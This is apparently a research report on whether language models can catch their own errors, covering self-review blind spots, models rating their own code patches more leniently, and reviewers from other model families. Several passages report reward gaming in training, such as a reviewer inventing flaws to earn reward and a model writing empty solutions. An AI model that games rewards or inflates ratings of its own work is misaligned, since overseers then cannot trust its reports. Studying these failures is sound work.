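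*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks with only its own prompted feedback. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, after large-scale training, or on tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately.

### What has changed since

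Newer models often give better answers after reviewing their own work. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of correction methods on several models. With Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, average accuracy rose from 75% to 82% on competition mathematics and from 19% to 41% on GPQA.

The second gain looks inflated. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The starting score of 19% suggests that something other than reasoning was wrong with the first answers. The samples were also small, at about 100 questions per benchmark. DeepSeek-V3, which had already learned to check its answers during training, gained little from the extra methods.

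How much self-correction helps depends heavily on the type of task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, cited above, tested five newer models on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, and self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers but spoilt 13.25%, so its accuracy fell slightly.

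The gains also tended to be larger on types of reasoning question whose answers were easier to check. However, the experiment didn't compare self-correction with taking a vote among several independent attempts, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models miss errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them or because the errors are in their own output. It places the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues, or with the question in a user's message, to which the model replies. For example, the question might be 1 + 1 and the erroneous answer 3. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently has the knowledge to correct it.

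The main test covered 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. The table shows their average accuracy and the effect of adding the word "Wait" after an error in a model's own output.

| Questions and errors | Error in the model's output | Same error, then "Wait" | Error in a user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, simple planted errors | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School word problems, planted errors | 18% | 80% | 88% |
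| Harder mathematics, errors from model-written solutions | 20% | 50% | 62% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a "blind spot", defined as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output / accuracy with the error in a user's message)

Tsui tested Claude Sonnet 4 separately. It correctly answered 97.4% of the word problems when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when the error was in its own output, a blind spot of 33% (1 − 65.5/97.4). The average blind spot across the 14 open models and all three sets was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Every case began with an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

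Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that seldom showed anyone correcting a mistake partway through a reply. In several standard training datasets, the typical reply contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of reasoning-model output, the typical reply contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

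A training experiment supports this. Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of longer reasoning that included corrections. On the word problems, the model's accuracy after an error in its own output rose from 2% to 36%, while its accuracy after a user's error fell from 65% to 56%. The gap between the two shrank mostly because the model did better after its own errors.

Tsui also changed the behaviour without altering the text. He measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between errors in their own output and errors in a user's message, then shifted it towards the pattern for a user's message. This raised the Llama model's accuracy on word problems with an error in its own output from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. So where an error appears affects whether the model uses its ability to correct it.

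When the error is in the model's own output, nobody asks the model to check it, which is an important limitation of the experiment for red-team review. The model has to interrupt itself to correct the error, whereas a user's message naturally calls for a response. The blind spot therefore measures how often models fail to correct themselves unprompted, and a model explicitly asked for a review may do much better.

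### When a model rates its own code

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did ask for a review. In their test of code correctness, models wrote patches for bugs in real software projects, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. A model then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, in one of three arrangements:

- **New context:** the patch appears in a user's message, with no sign of who wrote it.
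- **Previous turn:** the patch appears as the model's last reply, and the user asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 for the previous turn and 0.89 for the same turn. The reviewer therefore misranked about 1, 8 and 11 of every 100 pairs, respectively.

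Higher ratings alone wouldn't cause this, but the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. If every rating had risen by two points, the order would have stayed the same, and the system could have raised its pass mark to compensate. Suppose instead that a system accepts patches rated 7 or above, and a failing patch rises from 5 to 8. The patch now passes, and a pass mark high enough to reject it would also reject working patches rated 8.

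The bias appeared in all ten models studied, though not in every test. The AUROC figures seem to come from one reviewer, which Khullar and colleagues identify as Claude Sonnet 4 in one place and GPT-5 in another. The near-perfect score in a new context is also unusually high compared with other studies of reviewers. The drop is therefore better evidence than the exact scores.

Khullar and colleagues ran two further checks on a related set of patches with security flaws. In the first, they left the patch in a user's message and changed only the stated author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. So telling a reviewer that somebody else wrote the draft does little if the draft is still in the reviewer's own earlier turn. In the second, allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason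 for longer before rating didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Reviewing in the same conversation can still make sense. A follow-up question is easy to add and can take less computation, because the system can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. The loss in review quality may also be small for some tasks. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found only a small, statistically insignificant difference between fresh-context and same-conversation review. But when a rating decides whether code goes into use, a new context is a precaution worth the small extra effort.

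### Why tests on other authors' work are misleading

A developer will usually test every candidate reviewer on the same fixed set of examples with known answers, most of them written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues show why this overstates how well a model reviews its own work. Even in the previous-turn and same-turn arrangements, AUROC was 0.99 when another model had written the patches. It fell only when the reviewer had written them itself.

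Suppose a team plans to have a coding agent rate its own patches in a follow-up question. The team tests the prompt by having the agent rate 500 patches from an older model, finds almost no mistakes in the ratings and sets a pass mark. In use, the agent gives its own faulty patches higher ratings than it gave the older model's faulty patches, so more of them pass. The test missed this because the agent hadn't written the patches it rated. To avoid the problem, the team would have to let the agent write new patches, run them against real tests and compare the results with the agent's ratings.

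This seems to conflict with *Self-Correction Bench*, where models overlooked errors that others had planted in their output. Placing the errors there was enough to cause the effect, while in the code test the model also had to have written the patch itself. The difference probably comes from what the model was asked to do. A model continuing its own reply may carry on from whatever is there, while a model asked to rate a patch has to evaluate it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own work when rating it, but they don't know how.

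Each patch in the code test also came from a single step, without the long record of searches, failed attempts and decisions that an agent builds up over hours of real use. That record might strengthen the bias by supplying more reasons to favor the patch, or weaken it by showing unresolved problems.

### Training models to check themselves

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem during the training of a model for mathematical proofs. When an earlier version of the model was asked to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate reviewer easily found flaws. That reviewer had special training, so the difference may be only partly due to the model reviewing its own work.

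Shao and colleagues began by training a reviewer model to score proofs. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 1 (complete and rigorous), and the reviewer's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score. The reviewer could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. After they added its verdict to the reward, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the same second model graded them.

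They then trained the author to write a proof followed by a review of it. In simplified form, the reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-review

If the model rates a worthless proof as perfect, its self-assigned score is as wrong as it can be and the reward is 0. If its review correctly explains why the proof fails, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate review receives 1. The model therefore gains some reward by reporting a flaw, but much more by fixing it before it finishes.

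The trained model could use its own reviews to improve its proofs. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, its proofs improved as it got more chances to revise them, and the proofs it scored highest were better than average. However, the project's own trained reviewer graded the proofs, and the model that wrote them had started as a copy of a reviewer, so the two may miss the same errors.

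The contest results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded them. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 reviews. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human scored 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

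One model can therefore be both author and effective reviewer. However, Shao and colleagues didn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the huge number of reviews. The trained reviewer takes only the problem, the proof and the marking rules as input, so the method also relies largely on fresh-context review.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had a model review its own solutions by comparing them in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. A model that scores its solutions one at a time often gives most of them top marks. On one programming problem, 12 of 16 solutions received 10 out of 10, and the system picked one that was too slow. *V1* runs the comparisons as a tournament that matches solutions with similar results so far. With this method, gpt-oss-20B's accuracy on a set of programming contest problems rose from 66% to 73%.

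Singh and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to solve problems and compare its own solutions at the same time, running the code to determine which solutions were correct. At first, the training rewarded the wrong behaviour in two ways. The model learned to give every solution a middling score, which was never very wrong. It could also earn rewards by writing empty solutions, which were easy to recognise as failures. They fixed the first problem by rewarding only scores close to the true result, and the second by using only pairs with at least one correct solution.

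The final model did 6.5 to 7.3 points better than one trained to score solutions individually. Its first-attempt accuracy was also 2.7 to 8.7 points higher on three benchmarks than that of a model trained only to solve problems. Training on the model's current solutions worked better than training on a fixed set of its older ones. This fits the finding that how well a model reviews other authors' work poorly predicts how well it reviews its own.

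Unlike a red-team review, a comparison picks the better solution even if both are wrong. If every lamp estimate uses 4,000 burning hours, which is too many, the tournament can reject the one with a multiplication error and still choose one that is far too high.

Both projects also depended on information from outside the model during training. Shao and colleagues started with mathematicians' scores and later used software to do the labelling. Singh and colleagues ran the code. Neither result shows that a model could learn to check work that nobody can reliably judge.

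### What a fresh context can and cannot fix

Reviewing the draft in a fresh context removes the effects of framing, because the draft no longer sits in the model's own turn and the model can't continue an argument it has already committed to. In the code test, this change alone restored the reviewer's ability to separate working patches from failing ones. It requires no training or second model.

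Showing a model its own error in a user's message doesn't give it any knowledge or skill that it lacked when it wrote the draft. Tsui also took errors that small models had made unprompted and showed them to the same models in this way. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, compared with 62% to 91% for the errors in the main test. Many of the unprompted errors came from hard problems, which explains part of the difference. Tsui treats the low figures as a minimum for the share of errors the models knew enough to catch, but some of these corrections may have come from trying the problem again.

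Singh and colleagues' software test supports the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 bugs and then rated them, seeing only the bug report and the patch. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, and taking the highest-rated patch fixed 28.3%. Choosing a patch by comparing them in pairs fixed 33.3%, so at least a third of the bugs had a working patch among the eight. The ratings often failed to identify it, even though the model rated the patches without the context from writing them. The model also couldn't see the rest of the code, which may have mattered more than the fact that it was rating its own patches.

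*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* claims that stronger models make deeper errors. If that is right, errors that persist after a change of context may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve.

In the city's case, a fresh copy of the energy agent should be more likely to question the draft and could find the multiplication error. It would probably still accept 4,000 hours a year, because that is about eleven hours a night, which is normal for lamps that burn from dusk to dawn.

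## Reviewers from the same family and from other families

A model from another family might flag the 4,000 burning hours because its training data included cities that switch their lamps off late at night. But a second model only helps if its mistakes differ from the author model's and it is capable enough to catch the author model's mistakes. Most experiments change the reviewer's family and its ability at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two made a reviewer do well.

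### Itself, a relative or an outsider

In the study that introduced verifier gain, Lu and colleagues also compared reviewers by family. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and school word problems to graduate-level science. The main comparison uses 21 of these models. The other 16 are base versions, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each reviewer saw a question and a solution in a fresh context, with a prompt that attributed the solution to a student. The solution actually came from the reviewer itself, another model in its family, or a model from a different family.

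Verifier gain was smallest when models reviewed their own solutions, somewhat larger when they reviewed solutions from other models in the same family, and largest when they reviewed solutions from other families. The paper shows these gains only in charts, without numerical values. For the strongest solvers, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, self-review added almost nothing.

Lu and colleagues define families more narrowly than this report does. They count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although both come from Alibaba, and their DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Some of their cross-family pairs are therefore closely related. If reviewers from other families do better because they are less closely related to the model they review, these pairs should make that advantage look smaller than it is.

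Models that solved more problems were also more accurate reviewers overall. However, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers when the answers came from the same model or another in its family, and a slightly smaller share when they came from a different family. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from a second check because they already check their work while solving. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

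Correcting errors while solving could raise a model's false acceptance rate when it later reviews its own answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong on its first attempt and can spot 30 of those errors. If it reviews these drafts afterwards, it accepts 10 of the 40 wrong answers, or 25%. If it fixes the 30 while solving, only the 10 it can't spot are left, and it accepts all of them in a later review. Its false acceptance rate has risen from 25% to 100%, although it is no worse at reviewing. The same would happen with a reviewer from the same family that checks work in a similar way. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, because a phrase like "let me check" doesn't prove that the model checked anything.

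Part of the ranking may also come from the solvers' accuracy. A reviewer that accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones adds about 7 points to the accuracy of a solver that is right 90% of the time, and 26 points to that of a solver that is right half the time. A strong model that reviews itself is reviewing a strong solver, while the solvers from other families are weaker on average, so review can raise their accuracy more.

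False acceptance rates don't have this problem, but they depend on the author's strength, because stronger authors make errors that are harder to spot. A strong model may therefore accept its own errors because they are subtle, not because they are its own. The same doubt applies to the finding that reviewers accepted more wrong answers from authors whose solutions resembled their own. Strong models may resemble one another partly because they solve the same problems correctly.

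The gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems than for questions of fact, such as how many hours the lamps burn. Checking the answer to a question of fact takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### Errors with the author's name removed

Giving every reviewer the same errors can separate the effect of authorship from the effect of difficulty. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models, of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. When the models reviewed their own answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average, and almost half of their verdicts were mistaken.

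Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers that the six had produced, with authorship hidden. Jin and colleagues estimated that the odds of a model accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the error was its own, after adjusting for the model's general leniency and for how readily the other reviewers accepted each model's errors.

Odds compare how often a reviewer accepts errors with how often it rejects them, so a reviewer that accepts 60% of other models' errors has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying these odds by 2.3 gives 3.45, which corresponds to accepting 78%. Multiplying them by 8.5 gives 12.75, or 93%.

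A second test used 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong, to find out whether the models favoured all their own answers. The last two columns of the table show, in percentage points, how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Reviewer | Odds ratio for own errors | Own wrong answers | Own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 8.5 | +13 | +14 |
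| Gemma 4 | 5.4 | +36 | +10 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 4.4 | +18 | +8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.2 | +14 | +13 |
| Phi-4 | 2.4 | +6 | +13 |
| Lingshu | 2.3 | +19 | +5 |

All six models favoured their own right answers too. On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers, but three models showed no such difference. The simplest explanation is that a reviewer tends to accept whatever it would have answered itself, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues leave the cause open, but another of their tests fits this explanation. When the models answered questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. In a separate scoring of 1,503 such cases, only 8% of the new answers were correct.

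A fresh context therefore failed here, although it was enough in the code test by Khullar and colleagues. The image models seem to misread the image the same way each time, even when they can't see the earlier answer.

### Letting one observation decide

Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, applies only to answers the reviewer has accepted. It tests a single visible detail instead of asking again whether the whole answer is right. The model first produces a rival answer to the same question, without access to the accepted one. Suppose the accepted answer says a scan shows fluid around the left lung, and the rival says the right. A second call receives both answers but not the image, and generates a neutral question that would distinguish between them, such as "On which side is the fluid?"

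A third call receives the image and this question, but neither answer, and records its observation. A final call receives that observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer the observation supports. If that is the rival answer, the system withdraws its acceptance. The rival answer may also be wrong, but the system uses it only to find the detail worth checking, not as a vote.

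False acceptance fell from 71% to 45%, or to 40% according to another table in the paper. The best alternative, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer, had a rate of 59%. False alarms also increased. On one of the five datasets, the share of right answers rejected rose from 15% to 31% as false acceptance fell from 72% to 40%.

MirageCheck also needs about nine model calls per answer. Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary reviews. In cases where both gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76% of the wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%, so the extra calls alone don't explain the improvement.

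The method did less for final answers. When the models revised their answers over five rounds, ordinary self-review lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, accuracy stayed at 41.3%, so the better reviews prevented the decline but produced almost no net improvement.

For the street lamps, the rival to 4,000 hours might be 2,500, and the question that separates them might be "At what time do the lamps go off?" An agent that has not seen either figure would then look up the answer in the switching log. The log is essential because a text model without a source can only draw on the same memory that produced the 4,000, whereas the image models could look at the image again.

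### From small image models to frontier text models

The 71% rate is poor evidence about frontier text models. Small image models often failed even when given the evidence that settled the question. Jin and colleagues asked five of them where a marked structure lay in an image, for example in the left or right half, and gave them the deciding coordinate. The models gave a correct verdict in 57% of attempts, compared with 48% without the coordinate. Frontier models can be far better reviewers of text, as Claude Fable 5 was in the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues.

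The false acceptance rate also depends heavily on the subject. In a smaller comparison of five image models, it was 22 to 34 points lower on everyday images than on medical ones.

A model's preference for its own errors is more likely to carry over to frontier models, since a model of any size can repeat a misreading or a false belief, but its strength in those models is unknown. The comparisons in DeltaBench and Hard2Verify, which used stronger text models, gave mixed results and didn't fully separate the effect of authorship from that of difficulty.

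### How often two models share an error

Two published figures on shared errors seem to conflict. The higher one comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

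Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found much less overlap. They studied self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Each model answered trivia and science questions once with its most likely wording and 15 more times with some randomness, and an error counted only if all 16 answers meant the same. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

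The figures don't conflict, because they are shares of different things. Kim and colleagues leave out every question that either model got right. Tan and colleagues include questions that the second model got right, and count an error as shared only if the second model makes it every time. Their questions also allowed free-form answers, which can be wrong in more ways.

Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model answers 60 of those questions correctly. On 24 of the other 40, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, so they agree on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If the second model would repeat that answer in all 16 attempts on only 10 of those 24, the overlap by the stricter measure is 10 out of the original 100, or 10%.

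The relevant figure for review probably lies between the two. In this example, the second model would make 24 of the 100 errors itself on a given attempt, and as a reviewer it would probably accept most of those. It might also accept some of the other 76, because a written argument can persuade a model that would otherwise answer correctly.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also shows the difference between failing together and agreeing on the wrong answer. All 37 models it tested failed on only 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On those 160, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would give, to 100%. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because models that all answered correctly would then seem to share an error. Such mistakes could also inflate the figures from Kim and colleagues.

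### A different developer is no guarantee

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On HELM, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by only about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared architecture 8, both more than the 5 points added by high accuracy.

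Some models from different companies are almost interchangeable. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A team that picks a reviewer from a different company could still end up with a near copy of the model being reviewed.

If strong models increasingly fail in the same way, using a reviewer from a different developer will add less independence as models improve. But better models will also make fewer errors, so the total number of shared errors could still fall. The study only covers models from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from it how far the trend has continued since then.

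Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because the judge marked shared errors as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A red-team agent that works out its own answer and compares it with the author model's could make both mistakes. When a weak reviewer from another family checks a strong author model, rejecting right answers could be the more damaging mistake, since most of the author model's answers are right.

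### Kinship against ability

Tan and colleagues ran a small test that varied size and family separately. They trained a classifier to predict whether an answer by Qwen2.5-7B was right from a model's internal activity as it processed the answer. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.825 with only Qwen2.5-7B's activity, on science questions where the errors were all self-consistent. The table shows the result after adding a second model's activity.

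| Size of second model | Same family (Qwen2.5) | Other family (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.836 | 0.845 |
| 70 or 72 billion parameters | 0.869 | 0.879 |

Switching to the other family added about 0.01, and switching to the large model added more than 0.03. Models from the other family were slightly better at each size, but a large model from the same family clearly beat a small one from the other family. The second models didn't write reviews, so the test shows what information they contained, not what objections they would have raised.

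Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured something similar without training a classifier. A second model reads the author model's answer, and its token probabilities are used to calculate how improbable each word is. On a broad set of knowledge questions, this predicted errors better than the author model's own uncertainty did, with an average AUROC of 0.73 against 0.59. The signal was no stronger when the second model was much more capable than the author model, although a stronger second model did help on trivia questions. An unrelated model of similar ability can therefore be useful.

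Their results also include a case where a reviewer from the same family as the author model did better than one from another family. For a Llama author with 1 billion parameters, a larger Llama scored 0.82 on the knowledge questions and 0.94 on trivia without supporting text, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.79 and 0.74. The two reviewers scored the same on school word problems. The larger Llama could answer more of the trivia questions itself, which may explain much of its lead there.

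A weak reviewer from another family can perform very poorly. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of the wrong plans it checked. The same study tried to estimate reviewers' error rates from their repeated verdicts, but the method underestimated false acceptance for Qwen models and false alarms for a Llama model. A team that replaces its reviewer with one from another family should therefore measure both error rates again.

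*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) trained the same Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, using different models to score its answers. The best scorers came from other families, but the most successful was also the largest, with about 4 billion parameters. The smallest scorer from another family, with 270 million, produced the worst of the trained models. The Qwen scorers had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the comparison again can't separate the effect of family from that of ability.

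### Tests on stronger models

Two tests from 2026 provide evidence on whether reviewers from other families still help after accounting for ability. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) used two frontier models of the time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to write and review code. A reviewer could fix a failing draft or break a working one.

| Author | Reviewer | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Net |
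|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

When the models swapped reviewers, GPT-5.5 gained a net six drafts compared with reviewing its own work, and Claude lost ten, so an unrelated reviewer is not always better. The net-gain formula would predict this difference, because Claude wrote better code on its own and its drafts therefore had fewer failures to fix and more working code to break. GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts was also clearly useful, so same-model review is not always worthless.

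*When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) added a second model's verdict to a vote among several answers from one model. In 570 votes on mathematics problems, the second model's verdict raised accuracy by 24 points in the 59 close votes, while another answer from the original model gave no gain. The second model's verdict made no difference in the other votes, so accuracy over all 570 rose by only about 2.5 points. When the two models swapped roles, the added verdict lowered accuracy in close votes by 11 points.

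In a programming test from the same study, the outsider was about as accurate as the panel it joined, and adding it lowered accuracy in close votes by 24.5 points. Matching accuracy in this way helps isolate the effect of family, but the result rests on 14 close votes from nine tasks. In another test, a much stronger outsider raised accuracy by 17.5 points in 36 close votes. Overall, the results follow the difference in ability more closely than the difference in family.

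A cleaner test would take two reviewers from different families that perform equally well on work by models outside both families, and have them judge the same errors by an author from one of the two families. It would then repeat the test with an author from the other family. Jin and colleagues came close to this design with small image models, but neither of the tests on stronger models did. It is therefore plausible that cross-family review helps at the frontier, but the benefit is not yet well measured. Song's planted-error test has the same gap, since the mixed pair beat two reviews by Claude but did not clearly beat two by GPT-5.4, the better reviewer.

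### The dispute over mixing models

A related dispute concerns mixtures of agents, in which several models answer a question and another model merges their answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. The score is the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to answers written by GPT-4.

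Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, questioned whether the variety of models was responsible for the improvement from merging answers. They compared a two-layer mixture of six open models with a version that merged six answers from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, using the same merging model for both. The mixture scored 59.1%, and the six answers from one model scored 65.7%. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, so merging helped in both cases, but it helped more when all the answers came from WizardLM.

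AlpacaEval measures a judge's preference, which isn't the same as correctness. Li and colleagues therefore also tested three small specialist models on general knowledge, code and mathematics. In each subject, six answers from the best specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried. The margin was 3.75 points for code but less than one point for the other two subjects, and the comparison favored this method because the best model for each subject was known in advance. When they combined the three subjects into one test, two mixtures came out ahead, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

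Across more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that the quality and diversity of the answers both improved the result, but that quality mattered more. A single model can also supply some diversity. When Song compared repeated reviews by the same model, only about 52% of all the findings from two reviews appeared in both.

These results apply only partly to red-team review. A weak model in a mixture contributes whole answers, whose errors the merging agent may copy, whereas a weak reviewer contributes objections that another agent or an external check can test one at a time. A mediocre reviewer from another family that can point out late-night switching could therefore be worth consulting even if its own estimate of the saving would be useless. If its objections aren't tested, the false ones reach the author and can lower the quality of the answer, as a weak model's errors can in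 a mixture.

A reviewer from the author's own family can also have advantages that don't depend on different training. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several, including a narrower task, checks written by people, and several candidate answers whose disagreements show where to look. It also uses a separate context to challenge claims on which all the candidates agree, since comparing candidates would never flag these. In the city's case, the 4,000 hours would be reviewed at this step, and a copy of the energy agent could reject the figure if its task were to find the switching log.

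## Experiments on whole systems: whether a critic improves the final answer

Catching an error helps only if the final answer improves. The agent that writes the answer may ignore a sound objection, or accept a mistaken one and drop a correct figure. Some experiments have therefore compared the final answers of whole systems with and without a critic.

### Two designs and a fair comparison

An experimenter can test a critic by removing it from a working system and rerunning the same tasks (an ablation), or by adding one to a system that had none. An ablation can overstate the critic's value because the developers built the rest of the system around it, or understate it if another component catches the same errors. Adding a critic can understate its value if the other agents have no good way to use its report.

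Both designs also give the system with a critic more computation than the system without one, unless the experimenter lets the latter use the same amount in another way. The obvious choice is a majority vote over independent answers. In the first example of the net-gain formula, one round of review raised an author's accuracy from 70% to 75.5%, using three model calls for the draft, the review and the revision. Three separate drafts also take three calls, and if their errors are independent, at least two are right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. In this example, review is more accurate than a single draft but less accurate than a majority vote with the same number of calls.

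The vote loses this advantage when the drafts share an error, such as the 4,000 burning hours. Calls also differ in size, since a critic may have to read everything the other agents wrote. A fair comparison should therefore count tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, but most of the experiments below don't count them.

### A verifier that lists unsupported claims

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which three copies of one open model discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. One, two or all three copies had a false passage in their prompt that pointed to a wrong answer and was presented as extra information. No agent was told to deceive, so a misinformed agent resembles an energy agent that has read an outdated memo. The questions covered common sense, moral judgement and facts that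 take several steps to work out.

Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies that answered independently. The same number of copies had read the passage in both. When none had read it, debate and voting did about equally well, as the martingale model of debate predicts. When one of the three had read it, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models tested. The two agents that hadn't read the passage would have outvoted the third, but during debate they sometimes switched to its answer.

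Debate beat voting by up to 24 points in most cases where two or all three agents had read the passage, but it used about ten times as many tokens. Adding more samples to the vote might not have helped much, since most would have come from misled copies, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

The critic in this experiment was a verifier that read the finished discussion once. It had to list every factual claim that the question didn't support and mark whether each one seemed plausible, without proposing an answer. The agents received this list just before they gave their final answers and voted.

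Becker and colleagues added the verifier to debates with one misled agent. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers, depending on the model and the task, but never raised accuracy. On the 114 moral questions, accuracy fell by 7 points for one model and 8 for another, so in each case the verifier made about eight or nine more answers wrong than it corrected. These results are enough to doubt that it helped, but the sample is too small to show how much harm such a verifier usually does.

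Becker and colleagues got better results from a much simpler measure. They added one sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information might be wrong and that the agent should check it against its own knowledge. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true or absent.

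These 18 points can't fairly be compared with the verifier's zero, because Becker and colleagues tested the verifier only with one misled agent. With one misled agent, the warning helped by 6 to 10 points on the common-sense questions and, for one model, on the moral ones, which was still better than the verifier. The gains may also be smaller with ordinary misinformation, since the debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer.

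### Why the list did not help

There may have been little left to fix, because two agents without the passage can outvote the third. This is probably part of the explanation, but the warning raised accuracy in some of the same debates, so there was some room for improvement.

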